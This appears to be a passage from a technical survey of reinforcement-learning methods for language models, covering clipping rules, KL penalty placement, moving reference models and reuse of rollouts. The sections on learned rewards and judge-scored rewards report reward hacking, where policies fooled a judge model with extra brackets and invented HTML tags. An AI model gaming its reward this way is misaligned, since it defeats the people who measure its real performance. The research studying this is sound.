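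| Probability when sampled | PPO | DAPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0 to 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.64 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 to 1 | 0.792 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 |

Qi and colleagues argue that PPO limits rare tokens too tightly and common ones too loosely. In their example of a common token, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, and PPO allows this large change because the ratio is 0.81. But DPPO also allows it when $\delta$ is 0.2, the value in most of their large experiments, and at that setting DPPO is looser than PPO for almost every token. A second version of DPPO, which limits a KL divergence instead, would stop the same token at about 0.92. Since both versions did well, the gains probably come mainly from loosening the limit on rare tokens.

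In one experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing both the upper and lower ratio limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made learning faster and kept training stable. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept the policy varied but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as the policy lost its variety. *DAPO*'s focus on the upper limit therefore seems to address only half of the problem. The tokens that clipping blocked most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often begin a new step.

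Some limit is still necessary. On the small set of easy problems later used to develop BPCO, training without any limit collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of updates, which had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. Blocking only these updates stabilised training. PPO's ordinary lower limit would also block them, so this result doesn't favour DPPO's version.

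In five larger comparisons, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher AIME scores than GRPO with a raised upper limit. Qi and colleagues used DPPO as the clipping rule to stabilise training in BPCO.

These experiments support DPPO more strongly than its theory does. For responses of $T$ tokens and rewards of at most 1, one of the paper's guarantees subtracts a correction of up to $2T(T-1)D^2$ from the expected improvement, where $D$ is the largest total variation. With 1,000 tokens, this correction stays below 0.1 only if $D$ is below about 0.0002, a thousandth of the threshold DPPO uses. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position in a response.

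DPPO also did better than GRPO with a learned reward. After 150 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO, up from 59.4%. By step 450 the learned reward had risen from 51 to 70 with DPPO, but AlpacaEval scores had fallen, a sign of reward hacking. Clipping only limits how far the policy moves in each round, so it can't prevent a slow drift over many rounds towards responses that the reward model overrates.

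### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model. InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly in the loss, and these two placements train the policy differently.

Write $w_t$ for the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's. InstructGPT's penalty is the log-ratio, $-\log w_t$. GRPO uses

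$$w_t - 1 - \log w_t$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the log-ratio is 0.69 and GRPO's formula gives 0.19. With the probabilities swapped, the values are −0.69 and 0.31. Both formulas average to the KL divergence over tokens sampled from the policy, but GRPO's is never negative and usually varies less.

A formula that estimates the KL divergence correctly on average can still have the wrong gradient. If the log-ratio is in the loss, its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average update. The penalty then adds noise without pulling the policy back toward the reference model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

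| Formula | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Correct gradient, stable | No average pull, often unstable |
| GRPO's formula | Wrong gradient, collapsed | Gradient of a different divergence, stable |

The "different divergence" is the KL divergence with the two models' roles reversed, which also keeps them close. Of the two stable choices, the log-ratio in the reward did better. With Qwen2.5-7B and a $\beta$ of 0.05, it gave relative improvements over the other choice of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were not part of the training. With Llama 3.1 8B, the improvements were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

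Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend the opposite for reasoning. Let $d_t$ be the log-ratio at token $t$. The two placements, with a correct formula in each, multiply that token's gradient by

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} d_k \text{ in the reward, and } d_t \text{ in the loss}$$

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the first token of a 10,000-token response is penalised for the drift of all 10,000 tokens. This gives the correct gradient for the whole response, since an early token affects what follows, but most of the summed penalty is noise for that token. Zhang and Ba conclude that long reasoning with reliable rewards needs the penalty in the loss instead.

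The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens and compared placing the KL penalty in the reward with GRPO's flawed formula, while Zhang and Ba use a corrected formula and longer reasoning. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a simpler correction, half the square of the log-ratio, which has the right gradient for a single token when the rollouts come from the current model. These experiments used RLOO and GRPO. Noise may be less of a problem in PPO, because it can subtract the value model's estimate of later penalties and a $\lambda$ below 1 shrinks the distant ones.

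### What the penalty protects and what it costs

How much a KL penalty helps depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the answer and its format, and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

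| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without a KL penalty, policies trained against the judge learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's accuracy on the problems fell to 1.9%. When the program did the scoring instead, the penalty only hindered learning. The larger model's results come from single runs, but the drop is too large to blame on chance.

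Ackermann and colleagues' own method defends against reward hacking by penalising large gradients, on the theory that the hacking exploits narrow peaks in the reward. It beat the KL penalty in all four rows, reaching 67.8% in the last.

These results help explain why many verifier-based recipes have no KL penalty. *DAPO* drops it because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model. Without the penalty, the reference model also doesn't have to be kept in memory. Among recipes that keep the penalty, a light one seems to work better. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a coefficient of 0.0001 did better than 0.001.

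NVIDIA also used a KL coefficient of 0.0001 in a long training run described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). The paper argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models fresh from pretraining. NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well, and found that a small penalty helped preserve variety and stability. Shah and colleagues report that when the training data came from a policy many updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, and adding one in either of the two sound placements stabilised them.

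### A reference model that follows the policy

A fixed reference model eventually becomes an obstacle. The further the policy improves, the larger the penalty grows, until it cancels the gains from reward. Xu and colleagues therefore update the reference model's parameters with an exponential moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With $\eta = 0.99$, each update moves the reference model 1% of the way towards the policy. If the policy keeps moving steadily in one direction, the reference model trails it by about 100 updates. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves instead of how far it gets from its starting point. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a policy kept close to the original model would do poorly on hard tasks. In their ablation, updating the reference model helped programming much more than dialogue.

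Zhang and Ba used the same update with GRPO and found that it is stable only if the product of the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the largest curvature of the KL divergence stays below $1 + \eta$. The gap between the two models already oscillates once this product exceeds $\eta$. Their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%, but it also changed the KL formula, so the moving reference accounts for only part of the gain.

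Other recipes update the reference model in jumps. NVIDIA replaced it with a copy of the current policy whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving, and reset the optimiser at the same time. Scores were falling at the end of the first run, but rose again in the second, which used the same settings after a reset. This is fairly direct evidence that the reset helped, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new reference and how much from the fresh optimiser. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes the reference on a fixed schedule while training a model to give shorter answers. Its KL penalty keeps the policy from changing so fast that it learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason.

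A moving reference no longer ties the model to the original. Suppose one response earns 1 more reward than another and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. If the resulting model becomes the new reference and training repeats, the odds grow by another factor of 7.4. After five rounds the total factor is about 22,000, the same as with a fixed reference and a $\beta$ of 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues derive the general rule that $i$ rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/i$. If the extra reward was a reward model's mistake, each reset builds the error into the reference and lets the next round increase it.

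Resets have worked better in practice than this suggests. On a summarisation task with a learned reward, Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference model at fixed intervals. The share of summaries that beat a human-written one rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model, and no fixed $\beta$ matched that. They think the long training between resets led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate. Two of the other three models also improved, while the strongest fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. On general instructions, resets raised the score by 0.5 points at one model size and lowered it by 0.5 and 3.6 at two others. A moving reference is therefore safer with a verifier, whose accuracy doesn't fall as the policy moves away from the original model.

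### Reusing rollouts

PPO makes several updates from each batch (DAPO makes 16), so the batch goes out of date as the policy changes. A second pass over the same batch also reinforces lucky guesses that the policy already learned from in the first pass.

PPO's ratio corrects for the change in policy one token at a time, so it doesn't account for how small changes add up over a response. Suppose the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1.01 times what the old policy gave it. Every ratio is 1.01, so clipping does nothing, yet the whole response has become about 21,000 times as likely. The batch can therefore be a poor sample of what the current policy would write, even when every token's ratio is close to 1.

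The ratio can differ from 1 even before the first update of a round. Most systems generate text with one program and train with another, and rounding and other small differences give the same model slightly different probabilities in each. If the generation program gives a token a probability of 0.0010 and the training program gives it 0.0013, the ratio is 1.3, and PPO may clip the token before any update has changed its probability. The same difference of 0.0003 on a token with probability 0.9 barely changes the ratio. This is another reason why Qi and colleagues prefer a limit on absolute changes in probability.

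Faster, less precise arithmetic widens the gap. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored 50.9% on AIME 2024 when text generation and training both used 16-bit numbers, and 47.4% when only text generation used 8-bit numbers. Some of that loss may come from slightly worse responses rather than the mismatch. Using 8-bit numbers for training as well lowered the score to 36–42%, and recalibrating the clipping limits raised it to 46–48%.

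Many open-source systems calculate the ratio with the wrong old probabilities. They recompute these with the training program, so clipping doesn't account for any mismatch between that program and the one that generated the text. When Qi and colleagues switched a stable DPPO run to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. SAO's masking rule avoids the problem by using the probabilities recorded during generation. Skipping the recomputation also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter.
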